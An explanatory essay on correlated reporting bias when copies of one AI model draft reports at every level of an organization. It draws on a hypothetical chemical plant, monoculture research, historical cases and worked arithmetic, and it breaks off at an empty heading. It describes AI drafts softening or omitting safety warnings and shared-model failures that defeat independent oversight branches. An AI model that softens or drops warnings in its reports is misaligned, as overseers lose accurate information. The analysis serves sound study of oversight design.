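# Correlated reporting bias when one AI model drafts reports at every level of an organization

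## What does it mean for one model to draft reports at every level?

Correlated reporting bias is the tendency of several reporters to leave out or soften the same things. When people write the reports, different people leave out different things. Companies and governments now give their staff AI models that draft, summarize and check reports, and many give everyone the same model. If that model tends to omit something, the omission may recur at every level, and leaders may mistake the agreement between levels for confirmation.

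A hypothetical chemical company has twelve plants. At one of them, the maintenance team tests a storage tank's relief valve, which lets gas out before the pressure can burst the tank. The valve sticks in two tests out of five. The team records this in its notes and writes that nobody should run the tank until a new valve arrives, in about six weeks. The plant manager has an AI model turn the notes into the weekly site report, which mentions an intermittent valve issue and a replacement on order. A second copy of the model condenses twelve site reports into two pages for the regional manager, listing the valve as one of nine open maintenance items. A third copy writes the board's paper from the regional summaries and reports that maintenance is on schedule.

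No sentence in the three documents is plainly false given the information each copy of the model had, but the board still does not learn that a tank is running with a valve that may not open.

The company also has a safety office, whose inspectors visit the plants and report directly to the board. An inspector sees the same test log, and a copy of the same model drafts the inspector's report, which also describes an intermittent valve issue. The board now has two reports from different departments that agree with each other.

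### The terms

A model here means a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write and summarize. Training leaves it with a fixed set of numbers, called its weights. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as every other copy. Its context is everything it is given to read, which here means its role, instructions and documents. The plant's copy has the technicians' notes in its context, while the board's copy has only the regional summaries. Whether the copies share a reporting bias depends largely on whether their shared weights or their different contexts do more to shape what they write.

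The route from plant to region to board is a reporting chain, in which each level rewrites or summarizes what it received from below. The safety office reports through a separate branch that joins the chain only at the top. Filtering means leaving out, softening or reshaping information before passing it up. A summary needs some filtering, since a board that received every test log from twelve plants would not find the valve any sooner. Filtering becomes a problem when it removes what the reader most needs. In a same-model organization, copies of one model draft the reports at every level.

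Errors in such reports can be random or systematic. If the plant's copy of the model writes "tank 14" where the notes have "tank 41", the error is random, and a second run on the same notes would probably get the number right. If the model tends to turn a flat instruction ("do not run this tank") into a mild description ("the valve has an issue"), that is a systematic bias, and a second run would soften the instruction again in different words. When all the reporters have the same bias, it is a shared bias. It leads to correlated errors, which occur together more often than they would if each reporter erred independently. Correlated errors can also have other causes. If the technician misreads the gauge, every report further up will repeat the mistake, whether a person or a model wrote it.

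Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, make a similar distinction mathematically. They study classifiers (programs that sort cases into two groups) that all learn from one dataset, and ask how often they all get the same case wrong. Rerunning the learning procedure with fresh randomness makes these joint failures rarer when they come from chance in the procedure, but does little when they come from the data. In their worst case, the shared data happen to contain no member of some rare group, so every classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on the same members of that group. Copies of a language model have more in common than these classifiers do, since they share the finished weights as well as the data. In the chemical company, the counterpart would be an unusual kind of fault that the model's training text seldom described as urgent.

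### How organizations come to use one model

Software can have a reporting chain built into it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe several common ways of connecting AI agents, which are models with added software that lets them use tools and act with little supervision. One is a two-level hierarchy in which a senior agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns them to subordinate agents and merges the results. The subordinates generally do not see the whole task, and the orchestrator depends on what they return. Reid and colleagues describe this design in general terms and name no company that uses it. They say the status quo is for all the agents in a system to run on one base model, because building different agents takes resources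 and gives up the easier maintenance and predictability of standardization.

The other route needs no special software. An organization approves one assistant, and staff at every level use it for their paperwork. The largest documented case is GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with a military version of a single model, Google's Gemini, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this growth took six months. By the end of August the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

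Some of this use is reporting. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes it at the very top of the chain. Lower down, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining workflows at the 82nd Airborne Division and at its parent command, the XVIII Airborne Corps. So one platform is in use at adjacent levels of one hierarchy. However, none of these accounts follows a single document upward or establishes that one copy of Gemini summarized what another had drafted. For almost nine months, anyone in the department who drafted a report on GenAI.mil used Gemini, but on August 31, 2026, the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok.

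The practice is patchier in companies. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects early examples of managers who delegate to AI versions of themselves. The meeting-software companies Zoom and Otter.ai have piloted digital stand-ins for meetings and briefings, and other firms have lightweight assistants that handle approvals or reports. Hu and colleagues also ran workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined where this might lead, and participants suggested a clone that carries information between the layers of an organization. That role is speculative, but it points to a complication, since such clones would sound like different managers and could still all run on one model.

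Going by these accounts, parts of a same-model organization exist, in one case at large scale, but nobody has documented a complete one.

### From many firms to one

People worried about everyone relying on the same system before language models existed. Computer security researchers have long compared shared software to a crop that many farmers plant, where a single pathogen can destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the standard mathematical treatment of algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or very similar algorithms. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the identical ranking. The firms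 choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can be right to adopt the better algorithm and still end up with worse hires. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had ranked candidates independently, its own first choice would often still have been available. Under the conditions of the proof, the first choice from an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate shared one. An algorithm that is accurate enough makes up for this loss, so a firm gains by switching to it. But the switch also hurts the rival, which now finds the best candidate gone more often. If the algorithm is only just accurate enough to be worth adopting, the harm to the rival is larger than the gain, and when both firms switch,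 both do worse, even without any unusual shock.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from one shared algorithm to shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, and asked whether the same people are then rejected everywhere.

The damage may be limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version of the hiring problem (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper). They found that the best possible arrangement yields at most twice the value that the firms get when each picks its adviser selfishly. The proof assumes that an adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If advice can violate that assumption without limit, the loss has no limit either. The theorem is about hiring, so it only hints at what would happen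 with reports. Still, a model that reliably ranks a sticking valve below a late delivery violates this assumption, and the chemical company's board would be relying on that model for the cases that matter most.

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues applied the concept to a single organization and called it "monoculture collapse". They use the term to mean that agents on the same or similar models share strategies, biases and limitations, so they can all fail on the same input. In their example, a bank's fraud-detection system has five agents that do different jobs but are all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of language that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss it, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, where agents talk each other into an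 error, because agents in a monoculture need not communicate to fail together. They also warn that standardizing a whole government or multinational on one agent model exposes all of it to any flaw in that model, even though standardizing looks like the cautious choice.

The fraud case is hypothetical, and Reid and colleagues concede that there was little data on real failures. Gradient Institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, describes the idea as largely theoretical in 2025 but points to newer evidence that the errors of different language models are highly correlated. It warns that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". In a student prize essay, *The Flattening*, Hatmi (2026) tried to quantify the effect by simulating 200 employees of one firm who rely on the same AI. Average errors fell by 38 percent, but worst-case quarterly losses rose by 56 percent. These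 figures illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence of its real size, because they depend on Hatmi's assumptions, including that the AI is least reliable in the quarters when a crisis strikes.

### What changes when the levels share a model

Hatmi's employees and the Gradient Institute's fraud agents work side by side, but in a reporting chain the copies work one after another, and each reads what the last one wrote. Once the plant's report has left out the instruction not to run the tank, the regional copy cannot restore it, because the instruction is not in its context. This would be just as true of human authors or three different models. Using the same model at every level adds the risk that a level which does receive the warning may be inclined to drop it for the same reason as the level below. It could also help in places, because whatever gets past the first copy will tend to get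 past the others, whereas three people with different habits of omission may lose more between them.

The sameness looks more damaging between the two branches. A board hears from a safety office as well as from management so that one can catch what the other missed. Monoculture leads to a worse set of hires in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, but in the chemical company it means the board's second source is no longer much of a check. The board can't tell this from the two reports.

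Other differences make the problem milder. In the hiring model, neither firm gains by being the only one to give up the algorithm, so both keep it. A company has a single management, which bears the losses and can change the arrangement at any time. The firms also receive an identical ranking, whereas copies of a language model work from different documents under different instructions, so researchers have to measure how similar their errors are. People also still handle the reports between one copy and the next. The plant manager can check the draft against the notes and restore the warning, if there is time and the draft does not already look finished.

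The case against the same-model organization rests on three claims:

- Copies of one model err alike, even when they have different roles and different documents.
- Their errors compound on the way up, where the errors of different people would partly cancel.
- Nothing close to this has happened among humans.

These need separate testing. If a change of context is enough to make copies of the model err differently, little error would compound across levels. If every level of some human hierarchy has already distorted its reports in the same direction, the danger could be just as great, but there would be a record of what the distortion did and what, if anything, corrected it.

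## How do human hierarchies correct filtered reports, and when have they all erred alike?

The standard account of filtering dates from the 1960s, when two American economists studied government offices. Gordon Tullock had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before he published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. Downs (1967) developed the fuller theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military. Both wanted to know why people at the top of a large organization have such a poor idea of what happens at the bottom.

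### How reports shrink and bend

Tullock compared a hierarchy to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. An Econlib essay on his work quotes his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. For example, if a report passes through six people and each passes on nine-tenths of what matters, about half of it reaches the top. If each passes on half, less than 2 percent does.

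Much of this loss is unavoidable. Downs observed that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from, so somebody has to shorten them. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites his conclusion that when many officials each condense a report before passing it on, the last version will differ greatly in quality from the first. This can happen even when nobody has a motive to distort the report. In Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering*, an economist recalls describing a blizzard to his Louisiana students as a "hurricane with snow". The students understood how serious the storm was, but someone who heard the phrase later without the context might take it literally.

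Officials also distort reports to suit their own motives. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) sorts officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. Zealots are loyal to a narrow cause, advocates to their organization and statesmen to society as a whole. In the chemical company, a climber and a conserver might both leave out the sticking valve, while a zealot for tank safety would put it in the first line. Downs expected distortions to accumulate over many levels more often than they corrected themselves, giving top officials a picture that was too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions.

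Tullock attributed the optimism to how officials are promoted. A government office has no profit figure to measure performance by, so supervisors tend to promote people who agree with them. Mises Wire's *Why the Bureaucracy Keeps Getting Bigger*, a polemical restatement of his argument, imagines an envoy who reports that the president's policy is failing. The envoy's career stalls and does not recover even after the report proves correct. Colleagues who said all was well escape blame because nearly every other expert made the same mistake. If careers work this way, human reporters are safer making the same mistake as their colleagues than being the only one who is right, so they have a reason to correlate their errors even without software.

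### Why the remedies need people who want different things

Tullock's remedies mostly concerned supervision. Managers could limit the hierarchy to work that is easy to supervise, assign routine tasks, make random inspections without warning, or accept that subordinates will act somewhat independently. He thought random inspections would discourage office politics at low cost.

Downs recommended giving several officials overlapping duties, consulting sources outside the organization, and using bypasses, which carry information to the top without going through the levels between. Without these extra channels, wasteful as they look, he argued that leaders cannot check how much the official channel distorts information. He also expected superiors to adjust for a subordinate's known slant, which he called counter-biasing.

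Overlapping duties discourage officials from hiding problems because another office might expose them. A plant manager who hides the valve runs a risk if the safety office covers the same tank and gains by finding faults. If both offices earn a bonus for keeping the plant running, both have a reason to leave the valve out, and the board may get two reports with the same omission. Outside sources such as customers, journalists and public inspectors are useful because the board does not decide their promotions. A bypass lets a message skip some levels of the hierarchy, and it lets people speak whom middle managers would prefer to keep quiet. An employee who goes over a manager's head may want the manager's job, which is one reason such messages get sent and middle managers resist them. Downs's checks can therefore work even when officials are not honest, as long as they want different things.

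He also saw why organizations weaken these checks. A bureau is easier and cheaper to run when its members share goals, so bureaus recruit and train people to be alike. The benefit is immediate, but the harm appears only when everyone leaves out the same thing. Standardizing on one AI model has a similar appeal.

Rivalry alone does not make reports accurate. Stockfisch (1976), in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, described how the armed services and the central offices of the US Defense Department used studies to fight over the budget. The department spent $176 million on studies and analysis in the 1974 fiscal year. Many of the studies fed unproven data into unvalidated combat models, and they reached widely different conclusions that looked equally objective. Stockfisch thought that operations research in the Second World War had been better because it balanced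 theory with evidence. He argued that analysts could have done much of the same work in peacetime with simulated operations and field trials, and that the main difference was perhaps in their incentives to seek hard information. He wanted more field testing and budget rules that gave the services less reason to slant their studies.

A secretary of defense who reads two rival studies learns that the question is open. The chemical company's board may not learn this, since one model drafts both of its reports. The staff still have opposed interests, but these protect the board only if they show up in the reports, either because copies of the model write differently for different departments or because people correct the drafts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Farnam Street quotes, warned of a similar problem in safety systems, where extra components can share a fault that makes all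 of them fail, so parts designed to be independent may not be.

### What managers pass upward

Few researchers have measured filtering inside a real company. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) did so in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* to settle a disagreement between economists and psychologists. Economists had predicted that middle managers with more bosses would pass more ideas upward, since the bosses would catch the bad ones. Psychologists had predicted that they would pass fewer, because managers fear criticism or come to feel that sending ideas up makes no difference.

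The company made consumer goods and had about 50,000 employees in 66 countries. From 2006 until May 2008, it invited staff to submit ideas through an online form. A middle manager read each idea and could send it up to global managers, pursue it locally with colleagues of the same rank, do both, or reject it. Nobody rechecked rejected ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky analyzed 9,765 of these decisions and compared business units whose hierarchies differed in height and top-heaviness. They adjusted for factors including the idea's length and category, the manager's age and tenure, and the unit's size.

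Managers in taller hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. An additional manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas from below. Hierarchy height made no visible difference to how many ideas the same managers pursued locally, which suggests that the cause was the bosses rather than a general lack of enthusiasm. However, the comparison covers only three hierarchies, one for each of the firm's main business units, and other differences between the units could explain part of the result.

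A laboratory experiment with 60 students investigated the reason. In each round, a student saw ten ideas of uncertain quality, had enough money to check six of them precisely, and chose which to forward to one or two simulated superiors. Everyone earned more when the imaginary firm made fewer mistakes. Students forwarded an average of 5.68 ideas when there was no penalty or charge, 5.43 when they paid a penalty for each bad idea they forwarded, and 4.40 when they paid a fixed charge for every idea they forwarded, good or bad. The charge represented the time a manager loses answering superiors' questions. Adding a second superior reduced the number forwarded by about two more ideas per round under the charge, but made little difference under the penalty.

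The second superior mattered so much because the first also had to pay to pass anything on. Students who faced two levels could expect the next level to block their ideas, so they stopped paying to send them. People filter partly because they expect the level above them to filter.

These were suggestions for improvement, which are more pleasant to pass on than news of a faulty valve, so the 10 percent figure is weak evidence of how much bad news gets lost. But the mechanism is relevant to the comparison with AI. A copy that drafts a report doesn't lose time answering questions from head office and has no promotion at stake. If the model has not picked up the habits of people who do, a same-model organization could filter less than a human one. It would still have to condense, and the managers who approve its drafts would still want to avoid spending time on those questions.

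### Grain figures in the Great Leap Forward

In Tullock's and Downs's theories, officials distort reports in at least somewhat different ways. The claim that an organization using one model at every level has no close human precedent depends on that difference. In some well-known cases, however, the difference disappeared because the reporters answered to the same superior, relied on the same source, used the same method or just faced the same hard problem.

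In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake British industry and reach communism before the Soviet Union. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* links the campaign's unrealistic goals to widespread fraud and intimidation. Officials had grain targets, and a low figure looked like disloyalty. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) show in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that local officials competed to inflate their reported yields and please Mao. The figures rose again at each stage from village to county, province and capital, according to EBSCO's *Great Leap Forward famine*.

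In December 1958 the Chinese Communist Party's central committee announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons, about twice the previous year's 185 million. The government later cut the figure to 250 million. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) put the true harvest at 210 million, and EBSCO gives about 200 million, so the announced figure was nearly double the real one. The government set its grain quotas from such reports and took food that villages needed. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 to 55 million.

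Downs's outside sources were already gone. *The Great Famine*, a history chapter on the period, describes how the upheaval of the campaign wrecked the state statistical service and independent local monitoring, so Beijing could only add up what local party officials sent. The best-known dissenter, defense minister Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a letter to Mao at a 1959 party conference in Lushan, and Mao dismissed him. According to the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward*, the purge of supposed "rightists" that followed made misreporting worse. Mass starvation exposed the error, but Fan and colleagues find that the central government did not recognize how widespread the famine was, or organize systematic relief, until two years after it began.

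Historians disagree about how much the leaders were deceived. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, uses state archives to argue that the failure was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* states that Mao himself received many reports of the horror in the countryside and in March 1959 still ordered the party to take up to a third of all grain. Bad information was not the system's only problem. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* calculates that the country produced almost three times the food it needed for subsistence in 1959, and finds that regions with more food per person had more deaths. That pattern fits planners who could not easily gather or respond to new information when harvests fell. Mao may have known of starvation in particular places while his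 planners still worked from an absurd national total. The case is therefore strong evidence that every level of a human hierarchy can distort reports in the same direction, but weaker evidence that the distortion fooled Mao.

In a same-model organization, the common cause would be training instead of fear. People who lie out of fear usually know the truth, which makes the damage easier to undo. A village head who reported a record harvest knew how little was in the granary, and could have said so if the punishment had stopped. A regional copy that has received only "an intermittent valve issue" knows nothing more, so the board has to go back to the technicians. However, Chinese officials had strong reasons to suppress the people below them who knew the truth. A language model that softens a report does not punish anyone, so the technicians in the chemical company can still report the problem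 by telephone.

### Curveball

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all of their information about the laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the case in its 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

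German officers questioned Curveball and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw its role as passing information along and did not check whether he was truthful. Analysts elsewhere, who could not question him, read a long series of detailed and consistent reports. His claim went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment of all the agencies, and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. The commission also criticized the daily briefings for senior officials, because their repetition made very few sources look like many confirming reports.

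The errors correlated because the reports had a common origin, which was hard to see because there were so many of them. Analysts then kept believing the story because they shared the belief that Iraq had such weapons. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks took through one site, they dismissed the wall as a deception.

The one American official who had met Curveball before the war, in 2000, wrote to a superior on the eve of Powell's speech questioning his reliability. A senior CIA officer for European operations had heard from a German counterpart that Curveball might be a fabricator. The officer later said he had passed the warning on, but the agency's leaders did not recall receiving it. Nobody put a dissent on the mobile laboratories into the joint estimate. In the same document, however, the Department of Energy dissented over aluminum tubes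 that the CIA took for parts of a nuclear program. The department's specialists knew centrifuges and could judge the tubes for themselves.

The error came to light after the invasion, when investigators in Iraq spoke to Curveball's relatives and former colleagues and learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, before many of the events he claimed to have seen. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

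An organization that uses one model could repeat this failure, but so could one that uses ten, since all ten would work from the same false testimony. The remedy is to trace each report to its origin and count origins, not reports. That would have worked against Curveball, but it would partly fail in the chemical company. The board could trace management's report and the inspector's report to two different people who each saw the test log, and count two origins, but the same model would still have selected what both reports mention. A shared drafting bias also spreads further than a false source, because it affects every subject on which the model has that bias and recurs with each new report, whereas a false source affects one subject and a single notice can withdraw everything based on it.

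### Mortgage ratings before 2008

A mortgage security gives investors a claim on the payments from thousands of home loans. The issuer divides the claims into slices, and holders of the top slice lose money only if very many borrowers default. That slice's grade therefore depends heavily on how likely borrowers are to default together. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, did nearly all the grading.

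According to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83 percent of those it rated triple-A in 2006. The commission found that the firm's model gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The other agencies worked from much the same history, which contained no such fall since the Great Depression, so investors who compared two agencies' ratings were relying on the same assumption in both.

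Banks then bundled slices of these securities into new ones, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies graded those too. To do so, they generally used the grades they had already given the slices instead of going back to the individual home loans, so errors in the original grades carried over into the new ones. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a reporting chain in which one model summarizes its own earlier summaries.

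The agencies' errors came from financial incentives as well as their methods, since issuers paid for the grades and could take their business to another agency. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often made the triple-A slice larger than its main model supported. Securities with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The model alone would therefore have done somewhat less harm than the model combined with people who could overrule it, which is evidence against expecting human review to fix a shared bias.

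Some people inside the agencies had doubts. In December 2006 an S&P employee hoped in an email that he and his colleagues would be wealthy and retired before "this house of cards falters". Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's residential mortgage ratings, told Congress in 2008 that the firm had delayed adopting a better version of its model. A few hedge funds, seeking profit, bypassed the ratings by reading the loan data themselves, then bet against the securities. None of this changed the ratings until borrowers began to default. On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 securities and S&P put 612 on review.

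Like a model that a whole organization adopts, the rating methods worked well enough in ordinary years that people stopped questioning them, and they failed in conditions that their data did not contain. But outsiders could find and dispute the weak assumption because it was a statement about house prices, whereas a language model's assumption about which faults merit a board's attention has to be inferred from what the model writes. The hedge funds also stood to make a fortune by being right, and a regional manager who distrusts a summary has no comparable incentive.

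### Twenty-seven programs

Fear, a common source and fees all played some part in the cases so far, but a software experiment removed all three. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This method, called N-version programming, helps most if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

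Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification but did not cooperate. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program they trusted.

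Six versions never failed, and every other version was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) looked for the causes of the shared failures in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*. Sometimes several programmers had made the same logical mistake because that part of the problem was harder than the rest. In other cases they had made different mistakes that showed up on the same awkward inputs. The three researchers concluded that small changes in working conditions, such as giving each team a different programming language, would probably not help much. Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming,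 objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. More careful development might well have removed some of the shared faults, but it probably would not have made every part of the problem equally easy.

The case against same-model organizations assumes that separate human authors would make different mistakes, and the result weakens that assumption. If a fault is hard to recognize as serious, three plant managers may all miss it. A fair comparison would therefore be between copies of a model and people whose errors are already somewhat correlated.

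Even so, the partial independence of the students' programs helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million. A single version failed on about 700 on average, and a vote among three fully independent versions would have failed on about one. At least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer on every input, so any failure produced a disagreement that somebody could investigate. If 27 copies of one model misjudge the valve in the same way, there may be no disagreement to investigate.

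## When do reporting errors cancel, and when do they add up?

The harm from a shared bias depends on the kind of error and on how reports reach the top. If a model softens every report by the same amount, the distortion grows with each level. If it leaves out the same problems everywhere, fewer are lost along a single chain than if people with different habits wrote the reports, but the model can remove most of the benefit of having several branches. The rates in the arithmetic behind these claims are illustrative.

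### Shifts in tone

Suppose a technician rates a fault 14 on a severity scale from 0 to 20, and each of five levels then moves the rating by one point. If each level is as likely to move it up as down, independently of the others, the shifts partly cancel. After two levels there are four equally likely totals: +2, 0, 0 and −2. The average of their squares is 2 (4 + 0 + 0 + 4, divided by 4), and the typical size of the total is the square root of that average, about 1.4. Each further level adds 1 to the average square, so the typical shift after k levels is the square root of k. For five levels that is about 2.2, and the board will nearly always see a rating between 11 and 17.

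If every level subtracts one point, the errors don't cancel. After k levels, the score has dropped by k points, and the fault reaches the board as a 9. If the levels erred independently, only one report in 32 would drop this far.

This comparison unfairly favors people because it assumes that their shifts average out to zero. Suppose people subtract half a point on average, because most dislike alarming their boss, and vary by about a point around that average. After five levels, the rating has fallen by 2.5 points on average, with a typical scatter of 2.2 points around that. Averaging the reports of many such chains would remove the scatter but leave the 2.5-point drop. A model that subtracts exactly half a point at every level would also lower the rating by 2.5 points, but its typical error would be smaller (2.5 points against about 3.4) because it adds no scatter. So a same-model organization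 has worse ratings than a human one only if the model's shift is larger than the average person's, or if people's shifts mostly reflect individual differences.

The total shift can also approach a limit as a report passes through more levels. Suppose a model moves every rating halfway toward 10, the middle of the scale. Over five levels, a dangerous fault that starts at 18 becomes 14, 12, 11, 10.5 and then 10.25, and no number of further levels will take it below 10. The value 10 is a fixed point, meaning that rewriting leaves it unchanged. A routine fault that starts at 12 ends at 10.06 after the same five levels. The gap between the two faults has shrunk from 6 points to less than 0.2, so the board can no longer tell which one to worry about. Experiments on repeated rewriting are needed to find out which pattern real models follow.

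### Omissions along one chain

A board can still ask about a fault that is rated too low, but not about one missing from the report. Suppose a plant has 100 problems that the board should hear about, and each of four levels leaves out 30 percent of the problems it receives. If each level chooses what to omit independently of the others, 70 problems remain after the first level, 49 after the second, 34 after the third and 24 after the fourth.

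If all four levels would leave out the same 30 problems, the first level removes them and the other three remove nothing more. The board hears about 70 problems instead of 24, so correlation makes reporting through a single chain much more complete.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, proves a general version of this result for any chain that succeeds only if every stage does, with no later stage repairing an earlier mistake. If the stages fail independently, the chain's chance of success is the product of their separate chances. However they fail, the chain can never do better than its weakest stage. A chain of copies that all drop the same problems reaches that upper limit. A chain can do worse than it would under independence if its stages drop different problems. For example, if one manager drops cost overruns, another drops safety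 faults and the next two drop everything else, four levels that each discard 30 of the original 100 problems can together discard all of them.

Real levels also shorten reports by different amounts, since a board paper leaves out more than a site report does. If four levels leave out 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of problems independently, about 25 percent of the problems reach the board. If they all rank problems in the same order and cut from the bottom, only the largest cut matters, and 50 percent reach the board. That is good for the board as long as the ranking is sensible, but if the model ranks a sticking valve near the bottom, the valve is among the first items cut.

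### Omissions across several branches

Suppose that ten branches, each with four levels that drop 30 percent of problems, all see the same problem, and that the board needs to hear of it from only one of them. If the losses are independent, each branch fails to deliver the problem 76 percent of the time. All ten fail together about 6 percent of the time (0.76¹⁰), so the board hears of the problem 94 percent of the time. If the losses are identical, every level in every branch drops the same problems, so the board's chance of hearing stays at 70 percent regardless of the number of branches.

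| Number of four-level branches | Chance the board hears, independent losses | Chance the board hears, identical losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 70% |
| 2 | 42% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 94% | 70% |

An organization would hear about more problems if one model wrote every report, as long as it had no more than four branches. With five or more, it would hear about fewer. One model would still be better with two long branches, even though the second branch would report no problems that the first missed.

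Shorter branches move the crossing point. The chemical company's safety branch has only one level, so it reports a problem to the board 70 percent of the time. If it fails independently of the four-level management chain, both miss the problem 23 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.3), and the board hears about it the other 77 percent. One short branch is therefore enough to make independence the better choice here.

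By this arithmetic, an organization does best when all the levels within a branch drop the same problems, but the two branches drop theirs independently of each other. Each branch then delivers 70 percent of the problems, and the two together deliver 91 percent.

These figures leave out false alarms, which occur in more periods when branches are independent. Suppose each branch raises a false alarm in 5 percent of periods. Ten independent branches will then produce at least one false alarm in 40 percent of periods, compared with 5 percent for ten identical branches. A board may stop listening to alarms if it hears many false ones.

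The 94 percent figure also assumes that the board acts on a single warning. With independent losses, an average of 2.4 of the ten branches report the problem. A board that waited for six branches to report it would act less than 2 percent of the time.

Systems of AI agents often settle their differences by majority vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how voting fails when agents share a bias and converge on the same mistaken reasoning, which the paper calls "confabulation consensus". Its alternative method finds the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and asks another model which side has the better evidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method recovered the right answer in 65 percent of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. A majority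 vote, by definition, recovers none of these. However, the method needs a disagreement to examine, so it wouldn't help if ten reports all left out the same fact.

### Between independence and sameness

The realistic case lies between these extremes. Some problems are hard for almost everyone to recognize, as the students who wrote the 27 missile programs showed, and a copy of a model may mention a fault in one draft and omit it in the next. Suppose each level drops half of all problem types 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. The average is still 30 percent. For a given type, each level drops or keeps the problem independently of the other levels.

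In a single chain, an easy type gets through all four levels 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴) and a hard type 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), for an average of 36 percent. With ten branches, an easy type almost always reaches the board and a hard type does so 48 percent of the time, for an average of 74 percent.

The average for the single chain has risen from 24 to only 36 percent, about a quarter of the way to the 70 percent that complete sameness would give, while the average for the ten branches has fallen from 94 to 74 percent, most of the way to 70. At these rates, a partial overlap in what reporters miss brings most of the harm of complete sameness and little of its benefit.

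The overall figure of 74 percent also doesn't show that nearly all the failures concern hard types. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) similarly warn in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a group of AI advisers that is right 70 percent of the time on every question behaves differently from one that averages 70 percent over a mixture of easy and hard questions. A board that knows only the average accuracy of its reports can't work out how reliable several of them are together.

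### Problems that come back

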